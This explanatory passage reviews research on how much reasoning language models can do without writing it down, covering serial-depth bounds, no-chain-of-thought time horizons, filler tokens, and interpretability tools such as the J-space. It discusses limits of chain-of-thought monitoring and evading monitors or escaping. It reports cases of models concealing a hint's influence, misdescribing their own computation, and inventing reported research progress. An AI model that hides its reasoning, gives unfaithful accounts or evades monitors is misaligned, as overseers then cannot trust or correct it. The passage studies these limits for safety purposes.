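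With these gates, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The network is the same, but the new circuit does several operations in one gate, packs two 16-bit numbers into one wire, and computes rescaling factors in parallel with other calculations. A layer that looks back over 512 tokens now has a depth of 73 instead of 169. Figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same method. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

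For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of values in each vector, and length is the number of tokens. Each layer does four large sums one after another, two in attention and two in the feedforward network, which gives the factor of 4. The length term comes from adding up values across the text, and the 17 covers smaller sums and individual operations.

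In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³), processing a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model has a depth of 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the text length adds 80 to the model's depth, doubling the width adds 320, and doubling the number of layers adds 6,880.

This model's NLS depth stays at 6,880 if it writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary chain of thought, but rises 1,000-fold, to 6.88 million, if it takes 1,000 latent steps instead.

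By comparison, making transformers bigger adds little depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. They estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

Other designs fall in between. Running a whole transformer *k* times for each token, as some looped transformers do, multiplies its depth by *k*. If the early rounds can read what later rounds stored at previous positions, depth grows with the number of tokens. Some recurrent designs are much shallower than they look. Mamba, for example, updates a hidden state token by token, but its updates can be combined in pairs like the cup swaps, so an equivalent circuit needs only moderately more depth than a transformer.

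Companies rarely publish the designs of their most capable models. When people raised concerns about the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of its computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times deeper than they were. Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. The difference would matter if Astra passed hidden results back to earlier layers.

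### How far the number can be trusted

Whether the intermediate states count as readable can affect a model's calculated depth more than anything else. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, passes both tokens and continuous vectors from one draft to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated that it is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and only 1.1 times as deep if they are readable. The larger figure is based on 48 passes, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

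Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. When they cut the information in each vector down to the eight most likely tokens, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. This shows that the model can manage with information expressed in tokens, but a list of eight candidate tokens is harder to follow than a sentence. They concede that their argument is not conclusive, and Sheffield and colleagues class the same model as deep.

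The two definitions also differ on models that feed a weighted mixture of tokens into the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixtures as readable, because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. The mixtures are unreadable under the Redwood rules, because the model's original training did not include them. A chain of 1,000 such steps is therefore 1,000 times deeper under the Redwood rules than under the other definition.

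If a chain of thought drifts into gibberish during ordinary training, its tokens still count as readable under the Redwood rules, so the NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. A low NLS depth therefore supports only part of the necessity argument, and legibility needs a separate check.

Even a perfectly readable node may show a result without the reasoning behind it. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, if one draft from a diffusion model gives the answer 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

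Depth also doesn't measure how much a network computes in parallel. One multiplication and a billion simultaneous multiplications both add one level. A wide network can therefore compare a huge number of short plans at once without adding depth. Similarly, if many AI agents working together exchanged activations instead of text, the amount of hidden computation could grow enormously while the depth rose only a little. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that happens without passing through readable text.

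Some deep computations are harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an unusually high NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a repetitive procedure that rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned in training, so it could hardly hide any planning.

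Gates that take 256-bit values could do a whole run of this procedure in one step, but a larger table would bring the problem back. Sheffield and colleagues would prefer a measure that gives less weight to paths with very little computation. They are less sure how to treat Kimi K3, an open model whose recurrent form of attention also makes it deeper. They find its extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers. Both cases make small differences in NLS depth hard to interpret, but both increase it far less than a long latent chain of thought, which increases it a thousandfold.

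The bounds also describe how much serial computation an architecture allows, which may be far more than a trained model uses. The DeepMind program needs only the architecture, so it gives the same figure for random weights as for trained ones. A model that has learned to do four steps of arithmetic in a single pass can therefore have the same opaque serial depth as a model that can do only one step.

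## How much can current models solve without writing anything?

A network's depth limits how much a model can work out silently, but it takes testing to measure how much the model actually works out. No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing intermediate steps. The broadest tests express it as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

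In June 2026, the paper *Think Fast* estimated the no-CoT horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. From data on models since 2019, it predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Three months later, the same researchers ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that the model's horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast.

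### Fitting a horizon to Astra

The suite has 37 benchmarks, including school exams, chess puzzles, sudoku and spotting sabotage. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, and in the other six the model writes something longer, such as a program. The testers told Astra not to plan or use scratch space and to give its answer as the first token. They also set its reasoning effort to low and found essentially no hidden reasoning tokens.

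To get a horizon, they fitted a curve of this form to the results, after correcting for lucky guesses:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half.

For Astra's single-token answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of only 0.276. On such a flat curve, a task ten times as long as the horizon would still have a success rate of about 35%, so a small change in the data can move the horizon by hours. The 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail.

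The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimated horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. When they varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of the tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

One reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data supports the imaginary zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of all 2-to-4-hour tasks. The testers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so a fair suite would probably have included long tasks it can't do. The lower end of the interval stays between about 6 and 13 minutes under every assumption they tried, but the upper end depends mostly on the imaginary zeros.

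OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the horizon on competition mathematics alone and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the estimate may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The competition problems in the *Think Fast* suite gave a similar figure of 24 minutes, but this is weak evidence that the estimate is not inflated if Astra had seen those problems too.

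### What a minute of human work measures

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 was very uneven:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% | Too high to estimate |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 28% | 92% | Too high to estimate |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
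| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The highest horizon that the testers considered usable was 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. A person has to read such a record from start to finish, while a transformer can process all of it at once. Reading quickly helps less with a KenKen grid, where each number constrains the others. The time a person needs therefore depends on both the amount of material and the number of dependent steps, but only the number of steps bears on whether a model has to write. OpenAI's chief scientist said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is another reason not to treat an eightfold gain in time horizon as an eightfold gain in serial steps.

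Sixteen benchmarks each gave a usable horizon. The testers put the median of these at 2 to 3 minutes, though their table gives about 4. They suggest comparing this median with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes, and by that measure Astra hardly improved. But the comparison leaves out benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, including several on which it gained the most.

Even the perfect score on look-up chains of up to ten steps is weaker evidence of serial work than it seems. If all the links are in the prompt, a model can combine them in pairs, as it can with the cup swaps, so a ten-step chain takes four rounds.

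### Chains of facts

Pairing two facts is much harder when they are in the model's weights, because the model has to retrieve the first fact to determine which second fact it needs. Researchers call each retrieval a hop. "When was Obama's wife born?" takes two hops, one to Michelle Obama and one to her date of birth.

To rule out memorised answers, one independent tester made up 24 multi-hop questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with instructions to answer immediately. Four of them asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a certain city had named its airport, and the questions differed only in how they identified the city:

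| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a hop, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. This is better evidence of serial work than the time horizons are, because the final question stays the same and only the number of hops before it grows. The tester put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. However, the results come from repeated answers to a few questions, and Astra may have skipped steps. For instance, a model could associate Ulm with the Danube without first working out which of the town's rivers is longest.

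*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes how such shortcuts may arise. It found that models recall facts across the tokens of a question as well as up through the layers. The accumulating context can make the last fact in the chain more likely before the model has worked through the earlier ones. How much this contributes to the final answer is unclear, but it means a correct multi-hop answer can reflect better recall instead of more serial steps.

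*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that earlier models got many two-hop questions wrong even when they could answer each half separately. Often the model had found the intermediate fact, but its higher layers did not use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied activations from late layers back into early ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model failed because the second fact was available in layers that the computation had already passed by the time it found the intermediate fact.

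Training on more text doesn't quickly solve the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of those others was born. The transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that gap disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models' difficulty was in connecting them.

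### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Testers can also put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, an early, small study at Redwood Research, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, warned against assuming the same of larger models. Their small transformers learned to use filler, but only after training on examples of reasoning that could be split into parallel parts.

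Recent general-purpose models benefit from filler without any such training. Starting in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that filler helped several Gemini and Claude models. Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

Greenblatt also found that models do better at mathematics if the prompt repeats the problem. Unlike dots, a second copy lets the model process even the problem's first words using the whole question.

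Brauer and colleagues ran filler tests on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The accuracies below are without filler and with the best filler they report:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
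| Two-hop spelling | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since those positions can't attend to the question. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well on the first task, while scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse. Filler doesn't always help. The similarly large Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the spelling task and nothing on addition.

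In theory, the dots can't supply extra serial steps, even though the equations are a chain of four operations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 and saw the intermediate values appear in the same order of layers with dots as without them, but spread over more positions. In a written chain of thought, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task. The result fits the idea that extra positions let a model do each step more reliably or in fewer layers.

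When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were present in its activations but their sum was missing. On that task, the model had more trouble combining facts than recalling them.

Other results make it harder to treat every gain as extra reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. They tried 17 kinds of filler on one of them, Qwen3-235B. Every kind helped it count the variables in a piece of code, which is easy to split into parallel parts, but none helped with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, which are more serial. Theory predicts this pattern, but the model was so bad at the arithmetic to begin with that the comparison proves little.

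Filler can change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes. With multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped it most when there were five or ten. In the version without examples, some of the benefit remained even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions could not have been processing the question. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, normally got about 90% of the multiplications right but fell to almost zero after lists of animals or fruits, because it stopped using the short answer format and began to write at length.

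*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that smaller models can also improve, by up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice exams, and that larger models improve less. These exams test knowledge more than long chains of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about serial reasoning.

Even Astra benefited from counting tokens on some tasks. *Think Fast* found that 500 of them raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, and that 1,000 did no better. But on a benchmark of strategic scheming with numerical answers, just ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

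### Two problems at one position

Filler spreads work over many positions. To test how much parallel work fits at a single position, two researchers gave GPT-3.5 either one problem or two at a time and required it to answer with a single number. In the first test, the prompt contained a list in which every number from 1 to 30 pointed to another, and the model had to say which number it would reach after a given number of jumps. After fine-tuning on 900 examples, it could follow up to six jumps, though its accuracy fell as the number of jumps increased.

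The researchers then gave the model two much shorter lists, of six numbers each, and asked for the sum of the two end points. The model was nearly always right with one jump per list but could not learn to do two per list. Two jumps and an addition make a chain of three dependent steps, fewer than the six it had managed earlier, so serial depth was not the obstacle.

The results for arithmetic were similar. The model learned to do five alternating additions and multiplications on a single quantity. With two quantities, it managed about three operations on one and one on the other. The researchers found no sign that splitting a problem in two let the model do more steps in total. It did learn to add up around 50 numbers at once, so it could do a lot of simpler work in parallel. These results come from GPT-3.5, which is an old model, and it was unclear how thoroughly OpenAI's fine-tuning service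 could change it.

Newer models can do two things at once if filler gives them more positions. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a problem and a hidden condition, based on remainders after division, that its output also had to meet. With filler, the model met the condition without losing accuracy on the main problem. In the two-fact sums, too, DeepSeek V3 held the first fact mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones.

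### Which tasks still need writing

A few of these results may involve writing. When a benchmark asks for a program, each line the model writes becomes input for the next, so the answer can hold intermediate results. Adding the six benchmarks with longer answers raised Astra's estimated horizon from 18.7 to 25.4 minutes. Most benchmarks in the suite require a single-token answer, which is too short to hold intermediate results.

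Astra can solve many problems that take people ten minutes or more without writing anything. If difficulty means the time a person would need, this considerably weakens the premise that hard tasks require writing. The theorems concern serial depth, however, and no measurement so far shows a model exceeding the limit they set. Poor training had made models need to write more than that limit requires, and the results show that this extra need has shrunk. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had enough layers for some of the multi-hop questions it failed, and Astra now answers several of them every time.

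Readers of the Astra estimates disagreed about the implications for safety. One argued that even four minutes of silent planning is enough for a model to consider escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to explore the idea, and that it can do so repeatedly during a long task. Another thought 15 minutes to an hour would be too little for a model to evade good monitors or copy its weights to another computer, if AI companies are reasonably competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

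Current models still can't solve many tasks without writing. For one of its tests, OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve. Without a chain of thought, Astra also failed 85% of the KenKen puzzles and 69% of the sudokus.

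## What happens inside the model that the words leave out?

Tests without a chain of thought show how much a model can do, but not how it does it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by tracing which parts of a network contribute to an output, then changing those parts to see whether the output changes. They often find several processes running in parallel, even where the model's text reads as a single line of argument. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the computation behind a chain of thought as a mixture of step-by-step reasoning, parallel shortcuts and occasional after-the-fact rationalisation.

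### Several routes to the same word

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, traced Meta's Llama-2 7B while it wrote out solutions to puzzles about imaginary creatures. A typical puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The invented names prevent the model from answering from memory. Before answering, the model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is a tumpus, and so on.

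Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which independently collect information from earlier positions. For each step of the chain, Dutta and colleagues identified the heads whose output pointed to the correct next word, then traced where in the text those heads got it. In one puzzle, the model had written "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is", and the next word was "jompus". Three heads supplied it, drawing on four heads that had picked up the word from the question and four that had picked it up from the sentence the model had just written.

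The model used its chain of thought and bypassed it at the same time. Steps that only copied a statement drew on the question, while steps that inferred something new also drew on the chain. Some attention heads took the word from worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same creature appeared in an unrelated puzzle, so this route can produce the right word only by coincidence.

The text left out where the word came from, but it did not leave out a competing conclusion, since all these routes favoured the same word. The evidence is narrow because Dutta and colleagues studied one small model on one kind of puzzle, gave it six worked examples that fixed the form of the chain, and did not examine the feedforward networks.

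Parallel routes also appear when a model answers without writing out a chain of thought. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, studied questions that require an intermediate fact. The middle layers represented a set of candidates for that fact rather than narrowing to one, and a corresponding set of final answers became active in the output.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

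In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how features inside the network contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Two paths ran at the same time:

| Path | What it uses | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum in the nineties |
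| Exact | The last digits, 6 and 9 | A sum that ends in 5 |
| Both together | The two results above | 95 |

Neither path alone determines the answer. The exact path is also consistent with 85 or 105, and the approximate path with 94 or 96. But any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the last digit and a rough estimate together give the answer.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to the tens. This was right about the last digit but wrong about the tens, which came from an estimate. Carrying is also serial, because the tens digit depends on the carry. The network's two paths can run at the same time and combine in a later layer, which suits a transformer because it has a limited number of layers.

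The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which written reasoning conceals a shortcut. But the model gave its description afterwards, in reply to a question, so it was a self-report and not a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, it could have used the carried 1 in later passes. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own earlier computation. People usually describe the school method when they explain addition in writing, so a model trained on human text would probably describe it too, whatever its network did.

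In another traced example, the model did write out its reasoning before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted answer, choosing 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The model never mentioned in its derivation that the hint had determined this number.

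Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model can choose the last word of a rhyming couplet before it starts the second line. This plan is missing from the text only until the model writes the chosen word, a few tokens later.

These examples are detailed but few. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that this kind of tracing is laborious and covers only individual examples. Tracing can show that a model's text sometimes doesn't match its computation, but not how often.

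### When one route is removed

Parallel routes make it harder to find out what a model relies on. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another could compensate. They named this the Hydra effect.

In a possibly related result, Dutta and colleagues found that for each step of the creature puzzles, they could replace the output of between 475 and 663 of the 1,024 heads with an average value and keep at least 88% of the accuracy. But these were the heads they had rated least important for the task. Many may have had nothing to do with it, so the result does not show that other heads took over.

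Because of the Hydra effect, a component may have contributed to an answer even if disabling it leaves the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues extend this idea to written steps, and suggest that redundancy explains why deleting part of a chain of thought often has little effect on the answer. They count a step as causally irrelevant if changing it freely doesn't affect the conclusion. But if two routes can each produce the answer, the model may have used a written step it didn't need, and deleting the step only tests whether the model needed it.

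### A shortlist inside the network

A language model runs many processes at once, and something has to determine which of their results it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence that part of this selection happens inside the network, before the model produces any text. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

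The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something in language models that plays a similar role. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

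*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), with *t′* ≥ *t*

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the vector at the top of the network at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first vector shifts the second. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts, so that effects peculiar to one context cancel out. Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ and then applying the network's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

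Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. In the layers that matter most, only about 25 of these directions are typically active above chance at any position. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from so few directions the J-space. They tested whether the J-space has five properties of a workspace, mostly by swapping one word's direction for another's and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

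| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Instructions can change the contents | Ask it to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the J-space but not in the text |
| Reasoning uses the contents | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
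| Different processes can use the same contents | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match China |
| Routine processing does without them | Show a Spanish passage, then swap "Spanish" for "French" | The model names a French author when asked for one in that language, but still continues the passage in Spanish |

On 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate fact, the swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time with Sonnet 4.5. On a wider set that asked different questions about the same countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. The swaps failed more often when the original word had been only weakly present in the J-space, and they worked especially badly for number words.

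Sonnet 4.5 also held a planned rhyme in its J-space. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", it had "fight" there at the start of the second line and ended that line with "the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light" in the J-space, the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

The model can also do arithmetic in the J-space one step at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49, without writing anything else. The intermediate results 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers. Parallel computation can therefore include serial steps, and here the results of those steps were numbers the model could have written down.

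### How little of the activity can be put into words

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To compare its effect on the output with that of the rest, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping it for another concept's put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The outside part's effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

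The model can use information that doesn't appear in the J-space. In one experiment, it read text with lines of a fixed width and had to continue it. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it was using the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers appeared there only when the model was asked for the length of a line, which it gave as 46. Changing numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

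Two other experiments support the idea of a selection stage. In one, the model read lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the J-space after the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

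In the other experiment, they filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the vectors for two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. This measurement did not depend on the Jacobian lens, so it is the best evidence that the selection is real and not an artifact of the lens. But choosing between two readings of one word is a much smaller choice than choosing between two lines of reasoning.

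Written steps can partly replace the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's ten strongest directions at every position, across a range of layers, the model did much worse on questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics problems, it coped considerably better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have carried.

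A model's text may omit information that is present in its J-space. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. Words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the J-space while the model read them. Although this information was available for the model to express, its reply didn't mention the search results and instead reported research progress it had invented.

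The lens is an approximate tool. It has a direction only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it can miss content that takes several words to express. It also finds nothing coherent in roughly the first third of the network, which may mean that nothing reportable is there or that the lens fails at that depth. Because the lens picks out activations by their effect on words, the reporting tests were partly bound to succeed, so the effects on reasoning are more surprising and informative.

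There is little independent evidence so far. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary invited by Anthropic from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work. Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. A blog post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to the open models Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and trained a classifier on its readings to recognise unfaithful reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 74% over five datasets, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the lens picks up something useful in other companies' models, but none of these projects repeated the main workspace tests.

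### Does parallel computation rule out a faithful account?

Barez and colleagues argue from evidence of parallel processing that a single sequential account can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways, so chains of thought typically omit factors that influenced the answer. They expect the problem to persist in larger models and under other training methods because the basic architecture is the same, though they concede that most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

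Some of the support they give is weaker than it looks. They credit Dutta and colleagues with the view that visible reasoning is at best a selective and often lossy projection of the computation. *How to think step-by-step* doesn't make that claim, and one of its main findings is that the model does read its own chain of thought. To illustrate parallel computation, they describe a model dividing 24 by 3, but the papers they cite for the arithmetic are about addition. They also list three ways a model might find the square root of 144. Both examples are best read as illustrations, not experimental results. Adding 36 and 59 is a better-supported example of parallel computation.

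The main difficulty is the step from "many pathways" to "at most one". A model could write, "I estimated that the sum was in the nineties, separately worked out that it ended in 5, and combined the two." That sentence correctly describes two things happening at once, even though its words come one after another. Levelt's speaker likewise describes the rooms of a flat one by one, though they all exist at the same time. The argument needs a further premise about access, length or selection to reach its conclusion.

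One possible premise is that the parts of the network that produce the words cannot access the information a faithful report needs. The evidence for this is fairly good. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the wrong method for its sum, and most activity in Sonnet 4.5 lies outside the J-space. But the line-length experiment shows that some hidden information, in this case the number of characters, becomes reportable when a question calls for it. Reporting how the network arrived at a result may be harder than reporting the result, because the network must also represent its own procedure, and ordinary training on text doesn't clearly reward that.

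A report of every operation behind a model's answer would be too long to write. Llama-2 7B uses 1,024 attention heads on every token, and each word of the report would come from another forward pass that needed its own report. But nobody needs that much detail. Length is a serious obstacle only if an answer depends on a great many factors that each matter and cannot be grouped together, and the traced examples involve only a handful of factors.

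Selection would mean that the model could report the important factors but writes something else. Barez and colleagues appeal to selection when they write that models produce one narrative in order to be concise and plausible. This premise concerns training and habit more than architecture. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture, so a fixed architectural limit cannot explain why, in an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, R1 mentioned hints in the prompt 59% of the time and V3 only 7%.

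Barez and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A coarse summary can meet this standard because it doesn't have to mention every internal computation. One can test the summary by changing something it mentions and checking whether the outcome changes as it predicts.

The explanation "I added 36 and 59" passes such a test, since replacing 36 with 37 should give 96. The explanation about carrying the 1 is more specific, but it is wrong. It implies that the tens digit depends on the carry, when that digit came from an estimate. This error would matter to someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants the sum.

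The trigonometry derivation is wrong even as a coarse summary of the model's computation. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to reach 0.8 without the hint, but it reached 0.8 because of the hint. The model could have mentioned the hint in one short sentence. This omission is potentially the most serious of the traced cases, and parallel computation does little to explain it, because a purely serial system could leave out the same fact.

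The mismatch argument is also strongest for a single forward pass, where many paths contribute to one token. Over a long chain of thought, the text is part of the computation it describes. In the creature puzzles, half of the traced heads behind "jompus" took it from the model's own previous sentence. The other half bypassed that sentence, which a reader could not learn from the text. Parallel paths therefore make omissions easy to produce and hard to detect from the text alone, but they do not rule out a faithful account.

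### How far the comparison with people goes

People also misreport the causes of what they do. In an appendix, Barez and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions. They also cite research on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The hemisphere that controls speech would explain actions that the other had started, even though it had no access to the real cause.

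Barez and colleagues call the analogy with language models speculative and warn against treating models as human. If the analogy holds, it supports the premise about access more than the one about word order, because the patients could have named the true cause in a short sentence if that information had reached the speaking hemisphere.

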